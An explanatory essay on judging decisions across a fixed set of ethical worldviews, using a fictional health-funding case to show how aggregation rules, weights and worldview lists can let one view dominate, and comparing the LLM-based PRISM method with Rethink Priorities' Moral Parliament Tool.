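# Evaluating Decisions Across a Fixed Set of Ethical Worldviews, and the Risk of Value Collapse

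## What the evaluation does and what value collapse means

To evaluate a decision across a fixed set of ethical worldviews, evaluators judge it separately from each moral standpoint, combine the judgements into a single recommendation and record the dissent. A worldview is a set of moral commitments, such as who counts, what is valuable and how to treat risk, that is definite enough to rank the options. The set is fixed if the evaluators choose it before they examine the decision and don't change it afterwards. Using several worldviews is meant to stop any one moral view from deciding everything by default, but there is a danger that one view still does, while the others stay on the list without affecting the recommendation.

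Suppose a health authority can fund only one of three plans (the case and its numbers are fictional). Plan A pays for screening in the city and saves the most life-years, the years of life that people would otherwise lose. Plan B builds a clinic that the authority owes to a remote community under a treaty. Plan C does a smaller version of both. The authority uses four worldviews to evaluate the plans. Each worldview has a weight, which is its share of influence, and each plan gets a score from 0 to 100 under each worldview.

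| Worldview | Weight | Plan A (city screening) | Plan B (treaty clinic) | Plan C (smaller version of both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.40 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Egalitarian | 0.25 | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| Rights-based | 0.20 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Care-based | 0.15 | 0 | 60 | 100 |

The utilitarian worldview ranks plans by the total good they do, so A comes first, and C keeps a fair part of the benefit. The egalitarian worldview prioritises closing the gap between the worst-off and everyone else. B comes first because the remote community has the poorest health, and A gets 10 because some of the city's patients are badly off too. Under the rights-based worldview, the authority must first give people what it owes them. B honours the treaty, C honours half of it, and A breaks it. The care-based worldview considers who depends on whom and who would feel abandoned. C abandons neither group of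 patients, B leaves the city's patients waiting, and A abandons a community that has nobody else to help it.

These scores are debatable. A utilitarian who counted the loss of trust after a broken treaty might well give B more than 0. But with the scores held constant, any change in the result must come from a change in the procedure. Plan A is the favourite of the heaviest worldview and the last choice of the other three, which together hold 0.60 of the weight. Plan B is the favourite of two worldviews and the utilitarian's last choice. Only the lightest worldview favours Plan C, but none ranks it last. Which plan wins depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the separate judgements into one recommendation.

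A person can do all of this by hand, and software can do much of it. PRISM, for example, uses a language model, while the Moral Parliament Tool computes results from weights the user sets.

### Two reasons to consult several worldviews, and what the weights mean

One reason is moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. The authority's director might know exactly how many life-years each plan saves and still not know whether life-years matter most. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, MacAskill (2025) says that readers who think making outcomes better is morally irrelevant should not be certain of that, and should take their uncertainty into account when they decide. For a morally uncertain agent, a weight is a credence, so 0.40 means that the director thinks the utilitarian worldview is 40 per cent likely to be right.

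The other reason is that people disagree, though each of them may be certain of their own view. In this case a weight measures representation, so 0.40 means that 40 per cent of the residents hold something like the utilitarian worldview.

The table looks the same whether its weights represent the director's credences or the population's views, but different evidence should change them. A good philosophical argument can change the director's credences without changing what the population believes, while a new survey can change the representation weights without giving the director any reason to think the popular view is more likely to be true. Small weights also need different treatment. A busy director might reasonably round a credence of 0.01 down to zero, but in a region of two million, a representation weight of 0.01 stands for 20,000 people, and ignoring them is a political decision.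 An authority that averages its own credences with survey results gets a number that measures neither, and it should at least disclose this.

Value pluralism is a third idea, which people often confuse with the other two. *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a paper on steering language models by values, describes it as the view that there are several irreducible moral values, which can conflict and do not all fall under one master value. That is a claim about what morality is like, so a value pluralist can be completely certain of it and can live in a town where everybody agrees. Conversely, the director could split all of her credence among theories that each recognise only one value, without being a pluralist. Having four rows in the table does not make anyone a pluralist either. In the health case, the pluralist view that life-years and treaty promises both matter, with no common unit between them, would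 be a fifth row.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes value pluralism from political pluralism, which concerns the institutions that let people with different moralities live together. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) also applies the word "pluralism" to the outputs of language models. A model may present the whole range of reasonable answers ("Overton" pluralism), answer faithfully from a perspective on request (steerable pluralism), or give answers in the same proportions as some population (distributional pluralism). None of these depends on value pluralism being true; for example, a steerable model can produce the judgement of a utilitarian who believes in exactly one value.

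### Value collapse and its neighbours

Value collapse is the state in which only one worldview still has independent influence on the recommendations, however many the evaluators name. Suppose the health authority follows whichever worldview has the most weight, and therefore funds plan A. It would still fund plan A if every score under the other three worldviews changed. Those scores have no effect on the decision, even if the authority prints all four rows in its annual report.

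This definition is a stipulation, because "value collapse" has no settled meaning. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "value pluralism collapse" for what happens when training merges many people's values into one pattern of model behaviour. *The curve was stable the judgment was not*, a post about a 2026 article by Ryan SangBaek Kim, is about "normative-conflict collapse", in which competing values drop out of a model's reasoning before it reaches a recommendation. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* uses "homogenization" for the general loss of diversity in what models produce. These problems are related, but a remedy for one may not fix another.

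Preference collapse, a term from language model training, is the most exactly defined of the neighbouring terms. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect comparisons from human raters, fit a reward model that predicts which of two answers raters will prefer, and train the language model to receive a high reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers what happens if training only maximises the reward. Suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer answer 1 and 40 per cent prefer answer 2. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of such choices, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. A 60–40 split therefore makes r₁ higher than r₂ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model that gives answer 1 with probability p receives an average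 reward of p·r₁ + (1 − p)·r₂, which is highest at p = 1. The result is preference collapse, in which the model always gives answer 1 even though 40 per cent of raters prefer answer 2.

Developers normally add a penalty for straying from the starting model, so total preference collapse is a limiting case. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* proposes a different penalty, designed to make the model's preferences split roughly as the raters' do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the limiting case as a theorem and adds that the loss falls disproportionately on groups already underrepresented in the preference data.

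How developers merge disagreeing ratings matters even short of the limit. Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of model answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Raters differed on 85.3 per cent of the items, counting any difference on a five-point scale, even a 4 against a 5. Models trained on all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than models trained on majority votes. The result shows that a seemingly administrative choice can change what a model learns, though lower toxicity does not by itself mean that minorities had more influence.

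Preference collapse always favours the majority, but value collapse can favour a minority. In the health case, the decision would follow a worldview with 0.40 of the weight, even though the worldviews with the remaining 0.60 oppose it. The two can also be linked, since a model that has lost minority views in training is poorly suited to writing minority judgements later.

Value lock-in, a term from the literature on the long-run future, usually means that some set of values becomes entrenched for a very long time. Value collapse can be brief, since the authority can rerun a collapsed evaluation properly the next day. Lock-in can also preserve several worldviews at once, as an unamendable constitution might by giving four named moralities a permanent vote. MacAskill thinks that committing today to one particular vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake, given how much people still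 have to learn. He would rather aim for a society in which many moral viewpoints can flourish and major decisions follow careful reflection. A fixed set of worldviews is compatible with that aim as long as the set is fixed only for the decision at hand.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" for something psychological. The idea grows out of his account of value capture, for which Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, sets three conditions: an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; the agent's surroundings, often an institution, supply an explicit and usually simplified expression of some value; and that expression, without adjustment, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning in the relevant domain. Value capture can happen to groups as well as individuals. One of his examples is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations published with a long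 report on how grossly the ranking oversimplified quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely concerned with their place in the ranking.

One variety of value capture, which Nguyen calls application capture, closely resembles collapse in an evaluation. People still describe their values as they did before, but they decide by a metric. His example is an academic who would still say that he cares about truth and understanding but judges each of his articles by its citations. A health authority that professes four worldviews but decides by life-years is in a similar position. One difference is that capture requires a value from outside, whereas the worldview that comes to dominate an evaluation may be one the authority already held.

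For Nguyen, value collapse concerns what people stop noticing. "Explicit values narrow our attention", he writes in a talk abstract reproduced in a University of Oslo event notice, *C. Thi Nguyen* (2022). He adds that explicitness "represents a value as finalized", as if there were nothing more to learn about what matters. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* (White, 2024) treats value collapse as the result of sustained value capture. White argues that values direct attention and that explicit values put clear boundaries around it. The experiences that might improve a person's statement of their values mostly lie outside those boundaries, so the person has no motive to look for the gaps. White grants that the argument needs empirical support and cites a 2011 experiment in which people who had learned to associate a colour with money were slower at a later search task when that colour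 appeared, even though it was irrelevant. This is thin evidence for a claim about how people lose sight of what matters, and White admits that the experiment somewhat conflates value with reward.

However, Nguyen's worry applies to the evaluation itself, which makes values very explicit by expressing them as four worldviews with twelve scores. Even if all four worldviews kept their full influence, so that no collapse occurred in the sense defined above, the authority could still overlook anything that none of them scores, such as what the remote community thinks of the proposed clinic. SuperSummary's *The Score*, a study guide to Nguyen's 2026 book, describes a related fault that he calls "objectivity laundering", in which mechanical processing hides value-laden choices until they look objective. Giving weights to two decimal places can encourage this.

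### Where collapse can enter

Collapse can enter through the list of worldviews, the judgements, the discussion or the aggregation rule.

The evaluation begins with a list of worldviews. An authority could list four that all rank health plans by total benefit and differ only in how they count a year of illness, and it would have one worldview under four names. *Measuring the Machine* examines whose values dominate in language models and whose are absent. Someone should ask the same questions about the list before scoring begins, because no later step can restore a worldview the list omits.

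Even a good list of worldviews can yield bad judgements. The evaluator may score every plan by one standard of its own, whichever worldview it is supposed to apply. If it uses a language model to produce the judgements, that underlying model may do the same. If all four rows of scores were 100, 0 and 60, the authority would fund plan A with what looked like unanimous support.

Discussion can then make judgements that began separately less independent. Suppose the utilitarian case is presented first and the other worldviews' scores drift towards it because it carries the most weight. This is conformity, a change of judgement caused by others' stated positions rather than their reasons. But if the discussion revealed that nobody could staff the clinic, that would be a good reason to lower plan B's score under the care-based worldview.

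The aggregation rule can cause collapse even when every earlier step has worked well. A rule that follows the worldview with the most weight does this. Under some other rules, a worldview with very little weight can dominate the decision if the stakes are enormous by its standards.

*Value pluralism and AI value alignment* divides the subject differently, into criteria, origin, measurement, aggregation and legitimacy. Criteria and origin roughly match the list of worldviews, measurement matches the judgements, and aggregation appears in both schemes. Discussion has no obvious counterpart in the paper's scheme. Legitimacy is missing from the four places, and this omission matters to anyone who reads the weights as representation, because even if an evaluation avoided collapse entirely, the residents could still ask who gave the authority the right to choose the worldviews.

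Worldviews can agree without value collapse. In the table, plan B scores 100 under both the egalitarian and rights-based worldviews, but for different reasons. The rights-based score would fall if the treaty lapsed, and the egalitarian score would fall if the remote community became healthier than the city, but neither change would affect the other score. Judgements that depend on different facts are separate, even when they favour the same plan. An authority that mistook this agreement for collapse would discard the most useful result such an evaluation can give, a recommendation that holds whichever worldview is correct. It might even manufacture dissent to look balanced.

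The difference is harder to see with language models because they tend to produce agreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a benchmark of 1,618 moral dilemmas. Its earlier version (2025) reported that the models' judgements matched human ones where people largely agreed. Where people were divided, the models failed to reproduce the spread of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Four matching rows from a model are therefore fairly good evidence on a question that hardly divides anyone. They are much weaker evidence on the choice between city screening and a treaty clinic, and the authority would need to find out whether the four judgements were ever separate.

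## Two working systems, from question to recommendation

PRISM and the Moral Parliament Tool both turn a question into a recommendation, but in nearly opposite ways. PRISM takes a question in ordinary language, and a language model writes everything after that, from the separate judgements to the final advice. The Moral Parliament Tool does arithmetic on numbers that a person has entered.

### The seven worldviews in PRISM

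*PRISM* (Diamond, 2025), short for Perspective Reasoning for Integrated Synthesis and Mediation, describes a way to make a language model consider a question from several moral standpoints before it answers. Diamond intends it as a contribution to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values. Two long-standing problems in the field are that human values conflict and that a system with one fixed objective may achieve it in a way nobody wanted. In the forum post that introduced *PRISM*, Diamond says he wants to represent the range of human moral concerns without collapsing them into a single metric.

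The set has seven members, which Diamond calls "basis worldviews": survival-focused, emotional, social, rational, pluralistic, narrative-integrated and nondual. "Nondual", a term from contemplative traditions such as Buddhism, refers to a state of mind without a division between oneself and others. The seven are more like layers of moral thinking, from automatic concern for safety to the weaving together of many concerns, than moral theories like the health authority's four. A utilitarian and a defender of treaty rights could both argue from the rational worldview and still want different plans, so PRISM might produce seven judgements without separating the two positions the authority most needs to compare.

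Diamond's case for these seven worldviews begins with what he calls reflex generators, six brain regions that contribute to decisions at increasingly abstract levels. The basis worldviews correspond to increasing mastery of that hierarchy. A commenter on the forum post asked why those seven and no others, then read more of the paper and was impressed that the list came from a theory of the brain rather than the author's intuition. But a theory of how people arrive at moral judgements doesn't settle which judgements deserve consideration, and a list of worldviews needs some justification for that too.

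The hierarchy may also bias the result. If the worldviews run from least to most mature, a language model could easily treat the later ones as wiser, even without being told to. Some of the seven are also designed to reconcile the others. These will usually favor a compromise, so including them gives a plan like C extra support before the evaluations are combined.

### One question through five phases

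A run of PRISM has five phases:

1. In perspective generation, the model answers the question from each of the seven worldviews.
2. In synthesis, it merges the seven answers into a draft that is meant to balance them.
3. In conflict identification, it lists the conflicts between the worldviews and grades their severity. The grades include Moderate, High and Critical.
4. In mediation, it looks for ways to ease those conflicts.
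5. In the final synthesis, it writes the answer again in the light of the mediation.

Diamond prints the exact prompts in its appendices and follows a question about vaccine mandates through every phase. The model answered yes from five of the worldviews, gave a conditional answer from another, and declined to say yes or no from the remaining one. It then identified 18 conflicts and graded nine High, nine Moderate and none Critical.

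A simple vote would have recorded five in favour and made the matter look more or less settled. The list of conflicts is more informative, because two worldviews can both support a mandate and still disagree about who may refuse the vaccine, or why the state may compel anyone at all. The total of 18 conflicts is hard to interpret, though. The same model wrote the seven answers, divided their disagreements into separate conflicts and graded each one, so the total depends partly on how finely it divided them.

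When a worldview gives neither a yes nor a no, a written synthesis can still include a caution drawn from it. But an authority that wanted to count or average the judgements would have to decide whether to treat the missing answer as abstention, indifference or opposition, and that choice would change how much influence the worldview had.

Mediation can change the options, which a table of scores can't do. Suppose the health authority put its own four worldviews through the same phases, and the draft recommended plan C. The model might record a High conflict because C honours only half of the treaty, and then resolve it by adding a promise to finish the clinic next year. That promise could be the best idea in the evaluation, but the four judgements were made without it, and next year's budget may not cover the work. The authority would need to treat the amended plan as a fourth option and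 send it back to the first phase.

PRISM users should keep the draft from the second phase as well as the final answer, because comparing the two is the easiest way to see whether mediation changed the recommendation or only added sentences about who would dislike it.

### Balancing without numbers or stated weights

Diamond calls the balancing "Pareto-inspired". The term comes from economics, where one option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one. An option is Pareto-optimal if no available option dominates it.

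Suppose the health authority also had a plan D that scored 55 under the utilitarian worldview, 65 under the egalitarian, 50 under the rights-based and 90 under the care-based. Plan C scores 60, 70, 50 and 100, so it dominates D, and the authority could drop D without a loss under any worldview. But none of the original three plans dominates another, since each scores highest under at least one worldview. A strict Pareto test would keep all three, and the authority would need another rule to choose between them.

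PRISM doesn't run such a test. Diamond acknowledges that the balancing is "prompt-based", which means that the prompt instructs the model to balance the worldviews and the model uses its own judgment to do so. There are no scores, so an outsider can't work out whether a different answer would have served one worldview better without serving another worse. According to the forum post on *PRISM*, the balancing is supposed to avoid favouring one perspective "at the unfair expense of others". Most of the moral judgment lies in deciding what counts as "unfair", which the model does each time.

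The worldviews don't have stated weights either. PRISM relies on what Diamond calls passive prioritization, in which the worldviews most relevant to a question gain influence without anyone assigning it. This makes some sense, because a question about flood warnings has more to do with survival than with a community's story about itself, and equal weights would ignore that. But relevance depends on how someone words the question.

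The health case suggests how much this could affect the recommendation. If the authority averages the scores using its stated weights, plan C wins with 66.5, against 54 for B and 42.5 for A. Suppose the director instead asks what the authority should do about its treaty. The rights-based worldview seems especially relevant, so it gains influence and the other three shrink in proportion. Once its share rises from 0.20 to more than 0.36, plan B wins. If she asks how to save the most life-years, and the utilitarian share rises from 0.40 to more than 0.625, plan A wins. The facts and scores are the same throughout. Someone reading a table of weights might notice that 0.20 had become 0.37, but PRISM has no such number. If one worldview's share grew until the others no longer affected the answer, PRISM's output could still contain seven well-written perspectives.

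### The evidence for PRISM

Diamond's evidence consists of example outputs from a working prototype, on subjects such as public health policy and workplace automation. He compares PRISM's answers with those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, but had not run any benchmark tests when he published the paper. He also assumes that someone has reliably validated the context of a question. This is a large assumption, because if the model works from the false premise that the treaty clinic has doctors, its reasoning from all seven worldviews will include that error.

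The examples show that the procedure runs and that it leaves a record of assumptions and trade-offs that an ordinary answer would lack. One early user of the demo wrote that it felt like talking to a reflective person. But a model that has to write seven perspectives will mention more considerations than one that simply answers the question, whether or not the extra ones affect its advice. The comparison with GPT-4o can't show whether they do. To find out, someone would have to alter or remove one worldview's answer before the synthesis, run the later phases several times, and see whether the recommendation changed. The prompts are public, so anyone with access to a suitable model could try it.

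### How the Moral Parliament Tool turns a worldview into numbers

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose work includes tools for charitable donors, released the Moral Parliament Tool in 2024. The tool treats worldviews as delegates in an imaginary parliament that decides how to divide money between projects.

The user describes each worldview by what it considers important, under five components:

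- Beneficiaries covers which kinds of creature matter, and how much.
- Population covers whether it matters that someone is alive now, will exist soon or will exist only in the further future.
- Effect type covers the importance of creating good things as opposed to preventing or removing bad ones.
- Value type covers what makes an outcome good, such as pleasure, flourishing, or justice and equity.
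- Risk covers how willing the worldview is to gamble on doing a lot of good.

Each component has several entries, and the user gives every entry a number from 0 (no importance) to 1 (full importance). The tool comes with ready-made worldviews. The hedonistic consequentialist worldview gives full importance to pleasant and painful experiences and none to flourishing, while the welfarist consequentialist one values experiences and flourishing equally. The Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, values justice and equity but not pleasure, puts much more weight on preventing harm than on creating benefits, and is strongly risk-averse. Some Kantian philosophers would object to the zero for other animals, since they think we have duties to them, but the user can change that number.

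The user then describes the projects in matching terms. Rethink Priorities supplies 19 hypothetical projects, ranging from global health to the arts to the long-run future. For each project, the user enters the share of benefits going to each kind of beneficiary, each population and so on. Each project also has a scale, the amount of good it would probably do if it succeeded and one fully valued everything it did. Separate risk settings give its chances of failing, succeeding spectacularly and backfiring.

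From these entries the tool calculates how strongly each worldview supports each project. Within one component, it multiplies each group's share of the benefits by the importance the worldview gives that group, adds up the results and multiplies the total by the scale. Take a project with a scale of 100 that sends 90 per cent of its benefits to humans and 10 per cent to birds and mammals. Considering beneficiaries alone, the Kantian's score is 100 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0) = 90. A worldview that gave birds and mammals an importance of 0.5 would score 100 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 95. If it turned out that humans received only 30 per cent of the benefits, and birds and mammals 70 per cent, the user would correct the project's entry once and the two scores would fall to 30 and 65.

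As that last step illustrates, the system is deliberately designed to keep beliefs about what a project does in the project and beliefs about what matters in the worldview. The health authority's table doesn't separate them, so if the authority learned that screening saved fewer life-years than it thought, someone would have to reassess plan A under each worldview.

Finally, the user fills the parliament with delegates, whose numbers represent the user's confidence in each worldview. A person who is 50 per cent confident in Kantianism and 50 per cent confident in common-sense morality could appoint ten delegates for each. The user then picks an allocation method, the tool's name for an aggregation rule that divides a budget, and a chart shows how the money is divided. Each project also has a page that shows where it falls between the best and worst projects under every worldview, including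 those the user left out of the parliament.

### The same parliament under different rules

As a demonstration, Rethink Priorities built a parliament to represent effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. In the movement's 2019 survey, about 67 per cent of respondents identified most with utilitarian consequentialism, 12 per cent with other forms of consequentialism, 8 per cent with virtue ethics, 3.5 per cent with deontology (the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences) and 9.5 per cent with something else. So two-thirds of the model's delegates are utilitarians of various kinds. A quarter of these are negative utilitarians, who value preventing suffering but not creating pleasure.

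These weights are only a rough measure of representation. As Rethink Priorities points out, the survey didn't measure how uncertain each respondent was. The modellers also had to make some choices themselves, such as giving the egalitarian worldview a large number of delegates to represent members who focus on the treatment of animals, a group that can't be identified from the survey's answers about moral theory.

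The parliament considered nine projects: three in global health and development, three in animal welfare and three meant to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. With the same delegates and scores, the recommendation depended heavily on the allocation method.

| Allocation method | Basic idea | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Do what the worldview with the most weight recommends | Projects against global catastrophe |
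| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | Choose the highest average score, weighted by credence | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Delegates rank the projects and one project wins | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Choose what the most worldviews find acceptable | All the cause areas, though surprisingly little for global health |
| Moral Marketplace and Nash bargaining | Each worldview controls part of the budget | The widest spread of projects |

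My Favorite Theory produces value collapse by design, and the tool offers it as an ordinary option, so the software does nothing to prevent collapse. It does let the user switch methods and see how the allocation of money changes. If the recommendation is the same under every method, it doesn't matter much which one is right. In this parliament, the recommendation varied greatly between methods, and Rethink Priorities concedes that choosing between them raises a further uncertainty that the tool can't resolve.

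The results also depend on the projects' settings. One of the nine projects, the fictional Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to human existence in the hope of getting safety laws passed. By default, its scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project and more than ten times that of a shrimp welfare project. Even so, no worldview ranks it first, and in a parliament with equal representation it does badly under several methods. Making its scale ten times larger puts it ahead under Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining, but not under approval voting. The change makes no difference to person-affecting consequentialism, because the extra scale represents future generations and that worldview values only people who exist now.

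Nobody can measure the scale of such a project to within a factor of ten. It depends on how long humanity would otherwise last, how good future lives would be and how much of the credit belongs to the fund. Rethink Priorities says it chose default scales that made the worldviews' rankings look intuitive. This is reasonable for a teaching example, but the rankings can't then count as independent confirmation of those intuitions. If a health authority adjusted its inputs until the results looked right, its moral parliament's recommendations would reflect the views of whoever made the adjustments.

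Rethink Priorities acknowledges other weaknesses. Its staff struggled to agree on the settings, even after many hours of discussion and even though the tool was meant mainly for teaching. They also doubt that numbers suit every worldview, since a deontologist may care whether an action is permissible, not how much value it produces. In the health case, for example, giving plan A a score of 0 under the rights-based worldview makes breaking the treaty sound like a very small benefit, when a deontologist might say that plan A should not have been on the list.

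### A parliament for health decisions

Users can now load their own worldviews, projects and components into the tool from a spreadsheet, and Rethink Priorities has built several parliaments as starting points. One compares global health charities and includes the welfare of animals, which the charity evaluator GiveWell leaves out of its comparisons. Another divides money among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. A third, more speculative one covers strategies for expanding effective altruism.

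The parliament closest to the health authority's problem is the one in Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*. It replaces the original components with six that suit public health, including whether benefits go to the worst-off, whether a project saves lives or improves them, and whether it serves autonomy or well-being. It has six worldviews:

- Social Engineer wants to transform healthcare systems so that future societies are as healthy as possible.
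- Rule of Rescue gives priority to people in the most immediate danger.
- Capabilities wants everyone to have the freedoms and resources they need to flourish.
- Utilitarian wants the most well-being and the least suffering overall.
- Libertarian wants people to make their own healthcare decisions.
- Redress Past Inequalities wants to make up for past injustices in healthcare.

The same six worldviews can be used to judge projects on infectious disease, maternal healthcare or global health. In the infectious-disease example, each worldview had equal representation and extra money brought diminishing returns. Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness gave a slight majority of the budget to vaccine projects. When the parliament had to vote for a single project, vaccine outreach won under both ranked-choice voting and the Borda count, which awards points by rank. Maximin, which makes the least satisfied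 worldview as satisfied as possible, moved the money towards antiviral drugs, which two of the worldviews strongly favoured. These results would show an official that several methods support vaccines, but that the case for them is weaker if no worldview should be left very dissatisfied.

Adding more utilitarians and social engineers increased the share for vaccines. Rethink Priorities notes that changing the membership had less effect than one might expect. Part of the reason may be that this parliament gave all the projects roughly the same scale to isolate the moral differences. With equal scales, no project can win merely because its stakes are a thousand times higher under one worldview, so the example can't show how well the methods would handle fanaticism.

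*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues and since published in *Bioethics*, describes the approach as a simulation of democratic deliberation. Part of the motive is that real deliberative groups are slow and expensive, and a few participants can dominate them. A simulated delegate can't talk over the others, but it also can't tell them that the remote community has just lost its only nurse, or change its mind when it hears this. Calling this "deliberation" is generous, because the tool applies an aggregation rule to judgements that never change in response to each other.

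### What an outsider can check

Someone who distrusted a recommendation would have very different material to work with in the two systems.

| | PRISM | Moral Parliament Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Worldviews | Seven, from a theory of moral cognition | Whatever the user enters |
| Each judgement | Prose, with its assumptions | A score that follows from the settings |
| Weights | None stated | The number of delegates |
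| Aggregation | An instruction to balance the worldviews | A named method with a known formula |
| Options | The model can amend them | The projects on the list |
| Running it again | The answer may change | The same settings give the same result |

An outsider who has the Moral Parliament Tool's settings can recalculate everything. She can double the delegates for one worldview, or delete the worldview, and see exactly how that changes the result. She can also edit and rerun PRISM's published prompts, but a language model's answers ordinarily vary between runs, so she would need many runs to tell whether her edit caused a different answer.

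PRISM's advantage is that it gives reasons. If the remote community asked why its treaty had counted for so little, a PRISM report could contain an argument that the community's lawyers could answer. The tool, by contrast, would show only that justice and equity had an importance of, say, 0.3, and the people who chose that number would have to explain why it wasn't 0.6. But with the tool, the community could ask for a recalculation at 0.6 and learn whether the clinic would then have got the money. That isn't possible with a PRISM report, because nobody, including the person who ran the system, knows how much the treaty counted.

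## Choosing the worldviews and keeping them fixed

The health authority's table doesn't explain why it has those four rows. The authority could have drawn its worldviews from moral philosophy, psychology, the traditions people live by or a survey of its residents, and each source would have given a different list.

### Four places to find worldviews

Moral philosophy supplies the most familiar lists. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, use five theories:

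- Kantian deontology requires people to act on rules that everyone could adopt, and never to treat others merely as a means.
- Benthamite act utilitarianism favours the act with the greatest balance of good over bad for everyone affected.
- Aristotelian virtue ethics favours what a person of good character and practical wisdom would do.
- Scanlonian contractualism forbids acts if nobody could reasonably reject a principle against them, which gives great importance to the strongest individual complaint.
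- Gauthierian contractarianism follows the rules that self-interested people would accept in a bargain.

Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, go into more detail, with three families of five subtheories each.

| Family | Subtheories |
|---|---|
| Consequentialism | Act utilitarianism, rule utilitarianism, preference utilitarianism, negative utilitarianism, ethical egoism |
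| Deontology | Kantian deontology, Ross's prima facie duties (several duties to balance in context), divine command theory, contractualism, rights-based deontology |
| Virtue ethics | Aristotelian, Stoic, Confucian and Thomistic virtue ethics (the last adds Christian theology to Aristotle), ethics of care |

They built the hierarchy to train software that identifies which theories best explain a moral decision, using 450 cases, 30 for each subtheory. They say the list is not exhaustive and some of the overlaps are deliberate. Overlap is useful for studying how close two theories are, but in a vote it can cause one idea to be counted several times.

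Even 15 theories leave gaps. The hierarchy has no separate row for the authority's egalitarian worldview, and contractualism is probably the nearest match. Most of the entries are also Western. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trained a language model to argue from five assigned frameworks, acknowledges that all five come from Western philosophy and that it leaves out non-Western and communal ethics.

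Psychologists have made lists of what people care about. Moral Foundations Theory names care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in a later addition, liberty. Schwartz's theory of basic values uses four broad dimensions: self-transcendence, conservation, openness to change and self-enhancement. PRISM's seven worldviews, which come from a theory of the brain, are another such list. These lists include concerns like loyalty and sanctity, which many academic theories neglect, but they don't determine what anyone should do. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a utilitarian and a Kantian can both care about harm and reach opposite verdicts, because one adds up the harm to everybody and the other refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total.

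Fairness is just as indefinite in the health case. It could favour plan B, because the remote community has the poorest health, or plan A, because equal spending per resident would send most of the money to the city. "Fairness" can't be a row in the table because it doesn't rank the plans. The authority could still use the psychological lists to check whether its worldviews omit something that many people care about.

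Cultural and religious traditions usually come with verdicts, and with people who can object if the tradition is described badly. An authority might list Catholic, Sunni Muslim, Confucian and secular humanist worldviews, and the remote community's own tradition. It shouldn't assume that the secular worldview is neutral. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) compares a general benchmark for language models with a Christian one and treats them as separate moral orientations with sometimes incompatible priorities.

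But members of a tradition disagree with each other, and a resident who belongs to none, or takes a little from several, is not represented. The labels can also be very crude. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, adapted English moral dilemmas for Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish speakers, using language as a proxy for culture. They included every region where a language is spoken, so Madrid and rural Bolivia count as one culture.

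Finally, the authority could start from people's judgements and group residents who judge alike. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, infers a "value profile" from each person's answers, a written description of values that could have led to those answers, and then sorts people into a fixed number of clusters. These clusters predicted judgements far better than demographic groupings of the same size, so "the view of the over-65s" is probably a poor candidate for a worldview. To take an invented example, a survey of the region might find one cluster that wants to save the most lives, one that puts keeping promises first, one that wants to help the sickest first and one that wants a doctor in every district.

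A survey can only find views that its respondents hold on the questions included. It would miss a worldview with three adherents, however good their arguments, and it would omit the interests of animals and future people unless enough residents cared about them. Clusters are therefore a natural choice when the weights measure representation, but a weaker one when the weights are credences.

### Coverage and distinctness

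Huang and colleagues chose their five theories by three criteria. The set should span the major traditions of normative ethics, the theories should evaluate acts in qualitatively different ways, and researchers should have validated them for use with language models. The last criterion is practical, but it favours theories that appear often in models' training data. An authority that applied it strictly might never list the remote community's tradition. If a model cannot express a worldview, that worldview should still get a judgement, written by someone else.

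The other two criteria amount to coverage and distinctness, and they conflict because each added worldview improves coverage a little but makes overlap more likely. The authority can test coverage by changing one fact at a time. For example, it can suppose that the clinic would employ the community's own healers, or that screening would harm laboratory animals, and check whether any score changes. If no score changes in response to a fact that some residents consider morally important, the list has a gap.

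To show that two worldviews are distinct, the authority needs a case in which they rank the options differently. Testing a single decision isn't enough. The egalitarian and rights-based worldviews both put plan B first, but their rankings would differ if the treaty lapsed. If two worldviews still agree after a few dozen varied cases, they should probably share a seat.

### How three utilitarians defeat the clinic

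Suppose the authority ignores its weights and gives each worldview one vote for its favourite plan. Plan B, the clinic, wins with two votes, from the egalitarian and rights-based worldviews, while A and C get one each.

Now suppose a consultant objects, perhaps rightly, that "utilitarian" is too vague, and the authority replaces it with act, preference and negative utilitarianism. All three put A first. A now has three of the six seats, B two and C one, so the city gets its screening, even though no resident has changed their mind and the facts about the plans are the same.

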